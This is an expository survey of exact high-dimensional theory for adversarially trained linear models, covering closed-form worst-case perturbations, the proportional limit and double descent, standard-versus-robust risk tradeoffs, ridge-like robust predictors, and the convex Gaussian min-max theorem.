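# Exact high-dimensional asymptotics of adversarially trained linear models

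## Adversarial training of linear models and the proportional limit

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do less damage. It moves each training input, within a set distance, to where the model's loss is highest, then adjusts the model to lower the loss there. Engineers use the method mainly on neural networks, and most of what they know about its effects comes from experiments. For linear models trained on Gaussian data, theorists can calculate the effects exactly in the limit where the numbers of training samples and input dimensions go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

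Harmful changes to a model's input are called adversarial perturbations. In image classification, they can be too small for a person to notice and still change the predicted label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this weakness using a linear model, which computes an inner product by multiplying each coordinate of the input by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts every coordinate slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up, and with enough coordinates the total effect is large even though each change is small. In one experiment, a logistic regression model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

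Linear models are therefore vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as deep networks are, but they are easier to analyze because the attacker's optimal perturbation has an explicit formula.

### The training problem

Suppose there are n training samples. Each consists of an input x with d coordinates and an output y, which is a real number in regression and a label, +1 or −1, in binary classification. The model has a vector θ of d weights. It predicts ⟨x,θ⟩ in regression and the sign of ⟨x,θ⟩ in classification. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

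minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(yᵢ, ⟨xᵢ + δᵢ, θ⟩) ]

Here L is the loss, δᵢ is the perturbation of the i-th input, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest norm a perturbation may have. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. The choice of norm matters because an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, whereas an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε at once.

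Two quantities measure how well the trained weights perform on new data. The standard risk is the expected loss on unperturbed inputs. In classification, one usually uses the misclassification rate instead, called the standard error. The robust risk, or robust error, is the same average after an attacker with budget ε_test has perturbed each input to do the most harm. In classification, the gap between the two errors is the boundary error, the probability that the model labels an input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Whoever trains the model chooses the training budget ε, and may well do better with a value other than ε_test.

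The sample ratio is α = n/d. Notation varies across the literature. Here, δ denotes a perturbation, but it denotes the sample ratio in several of the papers and the budget in others.

### The attacker's best move

Take regression with the squared loss, and write r = y − ⟨x,θ⟩ for the residual before the attack. A perturbation δ turns r into r − ⟨δ,θ⟩. The attacker has d coordinates to choose, but they affect the loss only through the single number ⟨δ,θ⟩. How large can that number get? The answer is by definition the dual norm: ‖θ‖_dual is the largest value of ⟨δ,θ⟩ over all δ of norm at most 1. With a budget of ε, the number ⟨δ,θ⟩ can take any value between −ε‖θ‖_dual and +ε‖θ‖_dual, and the attacker goes to whichever end pushes r further from zero. The worst loss on the sample is therefore

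(|y − ⟨x,θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_dual)²

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state this for an arbitrary norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so ℓ2 attacks give (|y − ⟨x,θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖₂)². The worst perturbation is −ε·sign(r)·θ/‖θ‖₂, where r = y − ⟨x,θ⟩, which is a step of length ε parallel to the weight vector. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so ℓ∞ attacks replace ‖θ‖₂ in the loss with ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every coordinate by ε, with signs that all match or all oppose those of the weights.

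In classification the usual losses are decreasing functions of the margin y⟨x,θ⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right. Examples are the logistic loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the hinge loss ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). The attacker now just wants the margin as small as possible, and can lower it by at most ε‖θ‖_dual. The worst loss is

ℓ(y⟨x,θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_dual)

By the same reasoning, an attacked test input is misclassified when its margin before the attack is below ε_test‖θ‖_dual, so the robust error is the probability that this happens.

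For example, let θ = (3, 4), so that ‖θ‖₂ = 5 and ‖θ‖₁ = 7, and let ε = 0.1. In regression, take x = (1, 0.5) and y = 6. The model predicts 5, so the residual is 1 and the squared loss is 1. The worst ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the prediction to 4.5 and raises the loss to (1 + 0.1·5)² = 2.25. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation with the same ε is (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the prediction to 4.3 and raises the loss to 1.7² = 2.89. In classification, take x = (0.2, 0) with label +1, which gives a margin of 0.6. The ℓ2 attack reduces the margin to 0.1, so the predicted label is still correct, while the ℓ∞ attack reduces it to −0.1 and flips the predicted label.

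With the inner maximization gone, training is a minimization over θ alone. This problem is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex. For deep networks, the worst perturbation has no formula in general, so engineers search for it approximately by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

The closed form also shows that adversarial training is similar to classical regularization but not identical to it. Expanding the squared loss gives r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖_dual + ε²‖θ‖²_dual. For ℓ2 attacks, the last term is the ridge regression penalty, a multiple of ‖θ‖₂² that keeps the weights small. Ridge regression has no equivalent of the middle term, which penalizes large weights more heavily on samples that the model fits badly. In classification, the penalty is inside the loss, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, it nearly vanishes on samples classified with a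 wide margin, where the logistic loss is almost flat. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty remains no matter how well the model fits. In their experiments with networks for handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%.

### Letting n and d grow together

Classical statistics studies an estimator by holding d fixed and letting n go to infinity. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) applies this approach to adversarial training, with an attack budget ε that shrinks as n grows. For small ε, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε‖θ‖₁ times the average slope of the loss. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n, adversarial training has the same limiting distribution as ordinary maximum likelihood.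 If it shrinks more slowly, the bias from the attack dominates the sampling noise. At exactly the rate 1/√n, the two are of equal size, and a weight whose true value is zero is trained to exactly zero with positive probability. Among ℓp attacks with p above 1, only ℓ∞ has this useful effect.

Classical asymptotic theory is the right theory for a data set with hundreds of samples per variable. It assumes that the number of samples n is far larger than the number of variables d, and in that regime the trained weights converge to the true ones. It does not cover effects that appear when n and d are of similar size. The proportional limit does, by letting n and d both go to infinity while α = n/d stays fixed at, say, 2 or 0.5. The trained weights then do not converge to the true ones, because the number of weights to estimate grows in proportion to the number of samples. The errors converge to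 definite values that depend on α.

Ordinary least squares, with no adversary at all, is enough to show how much difference this makes. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, considered outputs of the form y = ⟨x,θ₀⟩ + noise, where θ₀ is the true weight vector, ‖θ₀‖₂² = r², the noise has variance σ², and the input coordinates are independent with unit variance. (This r is the length of the true weights and has nothing to do with the residual above.) With more samples than dimensions, least squares has a unique solution. With fewer, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the convention is to take the one of smallest ℓ2 norm, which is also the one that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. In the proportional limit the expected squared distance between the predictions of the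 fitted model and those of the true one is

- σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1,
- r²(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1.

The fixed-dimension approximation is σ²/α. The table compares the two for σ² = 1 and r² = 5, where a model that always predicts zero would score 5.

| α = n/d | Fixed-dimension approximation | Exact proportional limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
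| 0.9 | does not apply | 9.5 |
| 0.55 | does not apply | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | does not apply | 4.6 |

The approximation is fine with ten samples per dimension (α = 10), but it is off by a factor of two at α = 2 and useless close to α = 1, because the true error goes to infinity there.

A model interpolates when it fits the training data with zero error, and the interpolation threshold is the point where this first becomes possible. For least squares, the threshold is α = 1. As dimensions are added with n fixed, α falls, and the test error rises towards the threshold and then falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named this curve and connected it to the U-shaped curve in textbooks, which implies that a model should be just rich enough to capture the structure in the data.

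The error peaks at the threshold because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model has just enough freedom there to fit the sample, so the fit can be extremely sensitive to noise. The only solution must fit every random error in the outputs, which takes enormous weights. With more dimensions, the error falls again because many solutions fit the sample, and the smallest one can spread the same fit over more coordinates with a shorter weight vector. Hastie and colleagues show that the variance falls for this reason. The bias rises, however, because n samples give information about only an n-dimensional part of the d-dimensional weight vector, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. In the table, the variance falls faster than the bias rises until α is about 0.55, after which the bias rises faster.

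The second descent does not have to reach lower than the first valley, and here it reaches only 3.5, compared with 0.11 at ten samples per dimension. Hastie and colleagues do find cases where the heavily overparametrized model, with many more parameters than samples, performs best, but these require extra structure, such as true weights that line up with the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also find that ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every α when the input coordinates are independent with unit variance. Adversarial training also limits the length of the weights, so it may help in the overparametrized region too. Double descent is less well understood for neural networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as rigorously understood in linear regression, random features and kernel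 methods, but considers the general theory incomplete.

### Exact limits and upper bounds

Learning theory more often produces upper bounds, which show that the error is at most some expression in n, d and ε. Such a bound can guarantee a small error given enough data. But people also ask whether adversarial training raises or lowers standard error as ε grows, which ε is best, and whether one method beats another. An upper bound cannot settle these questions, because the error may fall while the bound rises, and the method with the worse bound may have the smaller error. An exact limit gives the error curve itself, so its slopes, minima and crossings are properties of the model.

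These exact results require the data to follow a particular distribution, and they usually take the form of a few equations in a few unknowns, which a computer then solves. They are exact only in the limit, whereas real data sets are finite, but this difference has turned out to matter little. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, compared their theoretical curves with simulations in only 200 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, and found close agreement. Their proofs need Gaussian inputs, though their experiments suggest that the results also hold for other light-tailed distributions.

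### Three data models and the results of 2020

Nearly all of the exact results concern one of three ways of generating data.

In **Gaussian regression**, x has independent standard normal coordinates and y = ⟨x,θ₀⟩ + Gaussian noise.

In a **mixture of two Gaussians**, we first draw the label y = +1 or −1, then draw x from a Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The two Gaussians overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes.

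With a **hidden linear rule**, the input x is drawn first, from a Gaussian with mean zero, and the label then depends on ⟨x,θ₀⟩ for an unknown θ₀. The label can be the sign of ⟨x,θ₀⟩ or random with logistic probabilities. The inputs form a single cloud, and the true boundary passes through its middle, where the data are densest. Many inputs lie so close to the boundary that a small perturbation could move them across it and change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

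The first exact results for adversarial training in these models appeared in 2020, prompted by puzzling experiments on neural networks. Adversarial training usually made networks less accurate on clean images, but it made them more accurate when training images were scarce, and in some experiments additional unlabeled images reduced this loss of accuracy. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (February 2020), Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani asked whether a model simple enough to solve would behave the same way. The paper treats Gaussian regression with ℓ2 attacks. It gives the exact risks after training at any α and the Pareto frontier, the pairs of standard and robust risk at which neither can fall without the other rising. The main tool is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces an optimization problem containing a large random matrix with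 one containing only random vectors.

Results for classification followed within the year. Taheri and colleagues solved both the mixture and the hidden linear rule, for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and other ℓq attacks. At about the same time, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyzed the mixture in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2022, first posted in 2020). They included the case where a linear classifier can separate the training data even under attack, which is the counterpart of interpolation in regression. Notation differs across these papers. Javanmard and his coauthors write δ for the sample ratio. Taheri and colleagues do too, but they have m samples in n dimensions, so their n is the d used here. Hastie and colleagues write γ for the inverse ratio, d/n. The use of α for n/d follows Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical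 Model for Adversarial Training*.

### How the budget must scale with the dimension

Unlike working with a fixed data set, taking d to infinity requires choosing how the attack budget ε scales with d. If ε is too large for the dimension, every attack succeeds and we can learn nothing about the training method from the robust error. If ε is too small, no attack has any effect.

The right scaling of ε with dimension follows from the probability that an attack succeeds. An attack can change a linear classifier's prediction exactly when ε‖θ‖_dual ≥ |⟨x,θ⟩|. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) states this condition for general attacks. If x has independent standard normal coordinates, ⟨x,θ⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖θ‖₂, so the attack succeeds with probability 2Φ(ε‖θ‖_dual/‖θ‖₂) − 1,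 where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a given ε, this probability depends only on the ratio of the two norms. For ℓ2 attacks the ratio is 1 in any dimension, so ε should stay constant as the dimension grows.

For ℓ∞ attacks the ratio is ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂, which is about 0.8√d when the weights look like independent Gaussian draws. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 then changes about 6% of predictions in 100 dimensions, about 58% in 10,000 dimensions, and practically all of them in a million dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues observed the same effect, which is measured here against the natural spread of the model's output. To keep the attack equally strong as d grows, an ℓ∞ budget has to shrink like 1/√d, so Taheri and colleagues write it as a constant divided by √d. A budget that shrank like 1/d would become harmless. Weights concentrated on a few coordinates are an exception, because their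 ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms stay close together.

For the mixture, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi reach the same rule from the geometry of the data. Adding 2μ to a point from the negative cloud makes it look like one from the positive cloud, and no classifier does better than guessing against an attacker who can make this change. They therefore measure the attack budget in units of ‖μ‖, using the attacker's norm. If μ has Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over d coordinates, its largest coordinate is 1/√d, which is again the ℓ∞ rate.

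The attack budget must also match the scale of the inputs. Some papers give each coordinate variance 1/d instead of 1, which makes the outputs ⟨x,θ⟩ smaller by a factor of √d. Every budget then has to shrink by the same factor. Otherwise, even an ℓ2 attack of constant size would eventually always succeed as d grows. Budgets from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking how each paper scales its inputs.

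In regression, the relevant comparison is between the attacker's contribution, ε‖θ‖₂, and the typical residual, since there is no label to flip. Javanmard and colleagues let the squared length of the true weights and the noise variance grow in proportion to d, then divide the risks by d. Under this scaling, the residual and the attacker's contribution both grow like √d when the ℓ2 budget is constant, so they remain comparable in size.

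## The best possible tradeoff in linear regression with unlimited data

With unlimited data, a learner can recover the true weights θ₀ of the Gaussian regression model exactly. No predictor has a lower standard risk than θ₀, but some less accurate predictors do better under attack. The Pareto frontier gives the minimum loss of accuracy needed to reach each level of robustness. No training method can do better than this frontier, however much data or computing power it uses.

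### The robust risk of a linear predictor

We keep the scaling of Javanmard and colleagues, in which the noise has variance dσ², the true weights θ₀ satisfy ‖θ₀‖₂² = dV², and both risks are divided by d.

Fix a predictor θ and draw a fresh sample. The residual y − ⟨x,θ⟩ equals ⟨x, θ₀ − θ⟩ plus the noise. Both parts are Gaussian and independent, so the residual is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance ‖θ − θ₀‖₂² + dσ². Dividing by d gives the standard risk:

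R = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂²/d

Recall that an ℓ2 attack with budget ε_test raises the squared loss from r² to r² + 2ε_test|r|‖θ‖₂ + ε_test²‖θ‖₂², where r is the residual. To average this over fresh samples, we need only the means of r² and |r|. The mean of r² is dR. The mean absolute value of a centred Gaussian is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the mean of |r| is √(2/π)·√(dR). Writing N = ‖θ‖₂/√d and dividing by d, we get

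robust risk = R + 2√(2/π)·ε_test·N·√R + ε_test²·N²

This formula is exact in every finite dimension. The d weights affect the robust risk only through R, which measures how far they are from the true weights, and N, which measures their length. The last term is the loss the attack would cause if the prediction were perfect. The middle term arises because the attacker pushes each residual further from zero.

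The constant √(2/π) comes from limiting the attacker to the same budget on every input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) analyzed an attacker who only has to meet the budget in root mean square over all inputs. This attacker does best by perturbing inputs with large residuals more, and the robust risk becomes (√R + ε_test·N)², the same formula with √(2/π) replaced by 1. They also found a tradeoff between the two risks.

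### Why the best predictors are shrunken copies of the truth

All predictors at a given distance ρ ≤ ‖θ₀‖₂ from θ₀ have the same standard risk. The robust risk increases with N, so the best of them is the shortest. By the triangle inequality, each has length at least ‖θ₀‖₂ − ρ, and only the one on the line segment between θ₀ and the origin is that short. Predictors further than ‖θ₀‖₂ from θ₀ are not Pareto-optimal, because always predicting zero has a lower standard risk and gives the attacker nothing to exploit. So every Pareto-optimal predictor is θ₀ multiplied by a number between 0 and 1.

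Javanmard and colleagues get the same result by calculus, along with the amount of shrinkage. Both risks are convex in θ, so one can trace the frontier by minimizing λ·(standard risk) + (robust risk) for every weight λ ≥ 0. Each term in the gradient of this sum is a multiple of θ or of θ − θ₀, and the terms can cancel only if θ is parallel to θ₀. The minimizer is θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ solves a pair of equations:

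γ = (ε_test² + c·ε_test·A) / (1 + λ + c·ε_test/A)

A = √((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²V²) / V

Here c = √(2/π), and A is the ratio √R/N at the solution. γ and A depend on each other, but the equations are easy to solve by repeated substitution. For σ = V = 1, ε_test = 0.5 and λ = 0, starting from γ = 0 gives A = 1, and γ then takes the values 0.46, 0.68, 0.80 and 0.86, converging to 0.93. The most robust predictor in this case is therefore θ₀/1.93, or about 0.52·θ₀.

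### The frontier in one case

The table follows the same case, with unit noise, unit signal and ε_test = 0.5, from the true weights down to zero.

| Predictor | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9·θ₀ | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8·θ₀ | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.7·θ₀ | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.6·θ₀ | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52·θ₀ | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.3·θ₀ | 1.49 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, the true weights do slightly worse than a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero. The frontier runs from θ₀, the limit of large λ, to 0.52·θ₀, the solution for λ = 0. Shrinking the weights further raises both risks, so 0.3·θ₀ and the zero predictor are not on the frontier.

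Near θ₀, a small increase in standard risk brings a much larger drop in robust risk. Shrinking the weights by 10%, from θ₀ to 0.9·θ₀, adds 0.01 to the standard risk and takes 0.11 off the robust risk. This is because the standard risk is at its minimum at θ₀, so a small step away raises it only in proportion to the square of the step, while the robust risk falls in direct proportion to the step. At the other end of the frontier, going from 0.6·θ₀ to 0.52·θ₀ adds 0.07 to the standard risk and lowers the robust risk by less than 0.01.

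As the test budget grows, the robust end of the frontier moves closer to zero, and in this example it reaches zero at ε_test = √π/2 ≈ 0.89. At that budget and above, no linear predictor is more robust than one that ignores the input.

### Why more data does not help

These formulas do not depend on the number of samples. An accurate predictor must respond to its input about as strongly as the true model does, and the attacker exploits this response. A better estimate of θ₀ therefore brings the robust risk closer to 2.05, although 1.76 is possible. Adversarial training has a different target, and Javanmard and colleagues prove that the method reaches the frontier as the sample ratio goes to infinity.

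Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, prove that adversarial training still reduces accuracy when the number of samples is much larger than the square of the dimension. They compare ordinary least squares with a model trained by gradient descent against a slightly smoothed attack. The gap in standard risk, relative to the variance of the outputs, converges to a positive number that increases with the budget.

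Label noise affects whether small attacks cause a tradeoff. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) measures both risks against the noise-free output ⟨x,θ₀⟩. With independent inputs of unit variance, θ₀ then minimizes both risks as long as ε_test is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so there is no tradeoff. Between 0.80 and 1.25, the most robust predictor is a shrunken version of θ₀, and above 1.25 it is zero. At ε_test = 1, it is θ₀/2. With V = 1, halving the weights lowers the robust risk from 1 to 0.90 and raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.25.

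The middle term of the robust risk explains the difference. Without noise, θ₀ has no residuals, so the middle term is zero. Shrinking the weights slightly creates residuals that the attacker can enlarge, and for small budgets this raises the robust risk more than the shorter weights lower it. With noise, θ₀ already has residuals, and shrinking the weights slightly barely changes their size. The shorter weights therefore lower the robust risk for any positive budget.

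The tradeoff depends on the attacker finding the worst direction. A random perturbation of length ε_test changes the prediction by only about ε_test‖θ‖₂/√d, a factor of √d less than the worst perturbation of the same length. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in Gaussian regression, the gap between standard and adversarial performance does not vanish as the dimension grows, but it does under probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement that disregards a small fraction of the possible perturbations.

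### Correlated inputs and ridge regression

Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so let the inputs have covariance matrix Σ. From here on, we no longer divide the risks by d, and σ² is the noise variance. The standard risk is σ² + (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀), and the formula for the robust risk still holds with ‖θ‖₂ in place of N.

The best predictors are again the shortest ones at each level of standard risk, but they no longer lie on a straight line. Finding them means minimizing (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀) + λ‖θ‖₂² for some λ, which is ridge regression with unlimited data. Its solution is

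θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀

Xing and colleagues prove that the most robust predictor for ℓ2 attacks has this form, where λ now denotes the ridge penalty rather than the weight on the standard risk used above. This penalty depends on the budget, Σ and θ₀ through an equation that usually has to be solved numerically. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, the solution multiplies the true weight by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, it retains 91% of the weight in a direction of variance 1 and 9% in a direction of variance 0.01. It shrinks weights on low-variance directions more because they contribute little to accuracy, while the attacker can perturb these directions as easily as any other.

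Such directions also make the tradeoff start at a smaller ε_test. In the noise-free setting, θ₀ stops being the most robust predictor once ε_test exceeds √(2/π)·‖θ₀‖₂/√(θ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹θ₀). For two directions with equal true weights and variances 1 and 0.01, this threshold is 0.11, compared with 0.80 when both variances are 1.

The ridge form also suggests a way to compute a robust predictor without adversarial training. Xing and colleagues estimate θ₀ and Σ by standard methods and plug the estimates into the formula. Unlabeled inputs can help with estimating Σ. In simulations with 300 dimensions, 200 labeled samples, sparse true weights and ε_test = 1, their method reached a robust risk of 1.14 with an estimated covariance and 0.99 with the true one. The best possible value was 0.78. The information about Σ in unlabeled inputs may be part of the reason unlabeled images helped adversarially trained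 networks in the experiments that prompted this theory.

### When robustness is nearly free

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, treat any attack norm and any covariance. The exact robust risk has the same form as before, with the dual norm of the weights:

robust risk = R + 2√(2/π)·ε_test·‖θ‖_dual·√R + ε_test²·‖θ‖²_dual

The robust risk is awkward to minimize exactly in general, but dropping its middle term changes it by at most a factor of 1.8 and leaves the regularized problem of minimizing (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀) + ε_test²‖θ‖²_dual. The solution to this problem has the lowest possible robust risk up to a constant factor. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the ridge solution with λ = ε_test². Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss does equally well, up to a constant, if it starts from zero and stops after a time of order 1/ε_test². For ℓ∞ attacks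 on independent coordinates of equal variance, the solution shrinks every weight of θ₀ toward zero by the same amount and sets to zero any weight smaller than that amount in magnitude.

They then ask how robust a predictor can be if its standard risk may exceed the minimum by only a given amount. Above a certain allowance, which they call the free lunch threshold, some predictor within the allowance is as robust as any predictor, again up to a constant factor. Below the threshold, more accuracy may mean less robustness. In the example with ε_test = 0.5, the true weights have a robust risk only 1.17 times the optimum, so there is no tradeoff by this coarser standard, although the exact frontier has one. The analysis can detect only cases where accurate predictors are many times less robust than the most robust ones.

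Whether this happens depends on how the true weights are spread over the directions of the input. Consider first the cases that Dohmatob and Scetbon call well-conditioned. For ℓ2 attacks, these include every problem in which the largest variance of the inputs in any direction is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. There is then a single critical budget:

critical budget = √(θ₀ᵀΣθ₀) / ‖θ₀‖_dual

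The numerator is the typical size of the true model's output, and the denominator is how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move it. No predictor is much more robust than θ₀ below the critical budget, or than always predicting zero above it, so robustness above the critical budget requires giving up on prediction. For independent inputs of unit variance, the critical budget is 1 for ℓ2 attacks and 1/√s for ℓ∞ attacks if the true model has s nonzero weights of equal size. Sparse models therefore withstand larger ℓ∞ attacks than dense ones.

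### When a large tradeoff is unavoidable

A robust and useful predictor can exist even when the accurate ones are fragile. Dohmatob and Scetbon construct such a case with power laws. The k-th direction of the input, in order of decreasing variance, has variance k⁻ᵃ with a > 1, and the true model's squared weight on it is k⁻ᵇ with b ≥ 0. The variance of the true model's output stays bounded as the dimension grows, but the squared length of its weights, which is the sum of the k⁻ᵇ, stays bounded only if b > 1.

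For ℓ2 attacks, the true weights are therefore near-optimal for both risks if b > 1. If b ≤ 1, their length grows without limit as dimensions are added, and so does the damage from an attack of fixed size. The most robust predictor avoids this by dropping most of the weight on the low-variance directions. For b < 1, its robust risk exceeds the noise variance by an amount of order ε_test^(2 − 2(1 − b)/a), which goes to zero as the attack budget ε_test does, in any dimension.

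In an example with 10,000 dimensions, no noise, a = 2 and b = 0, all true weights equal 1 and a typical input has a length of about 1.3. With ε_test = 0.1, the robust risk of the true weights is 0.1² × 10,000 = 100. Always predicting zero gives a robust risk of 1.64, the variance of the output. The ridge solution with λ = 0.01 gives about 0.27, and its standard risk is only 0.08, or 5% of the output variance. It keeps substantial weight on only the first couple of dozen directions. This small loss of accuracy reduces the robust risk by a factor of more than 300 compared with the true weights. Each further halving of the standard risk roughly doubles the squared length of the weights, and with it the last term of the robust risk.

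The same thing can happen with ℓ∞ attacks even if all coordinates are independent with unit variance. Let the true weights be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their squares have a bounded sum, but their absolute values add up to about log d, and this second sum determines how far an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the prediction. In a million dimensions without noise, the true weights have a robust risk of about 1 at a budget of 0.07. The regularized solution has fewer than 60 nonzero weights, a robust risk of about 0.17 and a standard risk of 0.03. As d grows, with a budget of 1/log d and vanishing noise, the lowest possible robust risk goes to zero, but the robust risk of the true weights does not.

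More data does not fix this either. In simulations of the power-law model with 10,000 dimensions, Dohmatob and Scetbon fitted ordinary least squares to increasingly large samples. As the fitted weights approached the true ones, their robust risk approached that of the true weights. That risk was near the optimum for b > 1 but far above it for smaller b.

They also make a rough calculation for two standard image data sets, using kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features. They use published measurements of how the variances and weights decay to get b ≈ 0.04 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and b ≈ 0.16 for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. Both values are far below 1, so the theory predicts an unavoidable tradeoff. They assume that the features are Gaussian and that the attacker can perturb them directly. An attacker who can change only pixels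 has less freedom, so the tradeoff for real images could be milder.

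## How the training problem reduces to a few scalar equations

With a finite sample, the weights that adversarial training produces have no formula. They solve a minimization over d variables that involves every entry of the data. But the risks depend on these weights only through their length and their distance from θ₀. In the proportional limit, both quantities converge to fixed values, which theorists find by replacing the training problem with one that contains no random matrix.

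### The primary and auxiliary problems

Ordinary least squares shows how the exchange works. We keep the scaling of Javanmard and colleagues and write the predictor as θ = θ₀ + √d·z. The length of z is then the error a = ‖θ − θ₀‖₂/√d, and the standard risk is σ² + a². Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let ω be the noise divided by √d, so that each entry has variance σ². Least squares picks the z that minimizes ‖Xz − ω‖₂. The length of a vector is the largest inner product it has with any vector u of length at most 1, so we can write the same problem as

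minimize over z, maximize over ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1: uᵀXz − uᵀω

The matrix now appears only in the product uᵀXz. Any problem of this type is called a primary problem, and its general form is

Φ = min over z, max over u: uᵀXz + ψ(z,u)

where ψ does not contain X. Its auxiliary problem is

φ = min over z, max over u: ‖z‖₂·gᵀu + ‖u‖₂·hᵀz + ψ(z,u)

Here g and h are random vectors with n and d independent standard normal entries, respectively. With 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, this replaces 500,000 random numbers with 1,500.

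### Gordon's comparison inequality

The mathematician Yehoram Gordon found in the 1980s how the two problems are related. For fixed z and u, the random part of the auxiliary problem has twice the variance of uᵀXz. Gordon therefore added a term ξ‖z‖₂‖u‖₂ to the primary problem, where ξ is one more standard normal variable. The two random functions then have the same variance at every point, and they differ only in how strongly their values at different points are correlated. For two points (z,u) and (z′,u′), the covariance in the primary problem exceeds the one in the auxiliary problem by

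(‖z‖‖z′‖ − zᵀz′)·(‖u‖‖u′‖ − uᵀu′)

as Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*, set out. Neither factor can be negative, and the product is zero when z = z′. Values at different z are therefore at least as strongly correlated in the primary problem as in the auxiliary one. A minimum over weakly correlated values tends to be lower, because there are more independent chances for one of them to be very low. Gordon's inequality makes this precise: the auxiliary problem is at least as likely as the modified primary problem to have a value below any given number.

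Removing the extra term costs only a factor of 2, as Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, show. Half the time ξ is negative, and then the extra term can only lower the value of the problem. Hence, for every number c,

P(Φ < c) ≤ 2·P(φ ≤ c)

So if φ almost always exceeds some level, Φ does too. A standard application is to bound the smallest singular value of X, which is the least that X stretches any vector of length 1. The auxiliary problem has the value ‖g‖₂ − ‖h‖₂, which is about √n − √d. For n = 1,000 and d = 500 this is about 9.3, and the inequality implies that the smallest singular value has less than a 1% chance of being below 4.2.

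### What convexity adds

Gordon's inequality bounds Φ only from below. Building on work by Mihailo Stojnic, Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved a matching upper bound for the case where z and u range over closed, bounded convex sets and ψ is convex in z and concave in u. By a classical theorem, swapping the minimum and maximum in the primary problem then leaves Φ unchanged. So −Φ is the value of another min-max problem of the same type, with the minimum over u and the maximum over z. Applying Gordon's inequality to this problem gives a lower bound on −Φ, and therefore an upper bound on Φ. The auxiliary problem need not be convex, because for that problem the argument uses only the fact that a max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max.

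The result is the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, or CGMT. For any number c and any t > 0,

P(|Φ − c| > t) ≤ 2·P(|φ − c| ≥ t)

This holds for every n and d. If φ converges to a value as the dimensions grow, Φ converges to the same value. The theorem gives no upper bound on the smallest singular value, because the unit vectors form a sphere, which is not convex.

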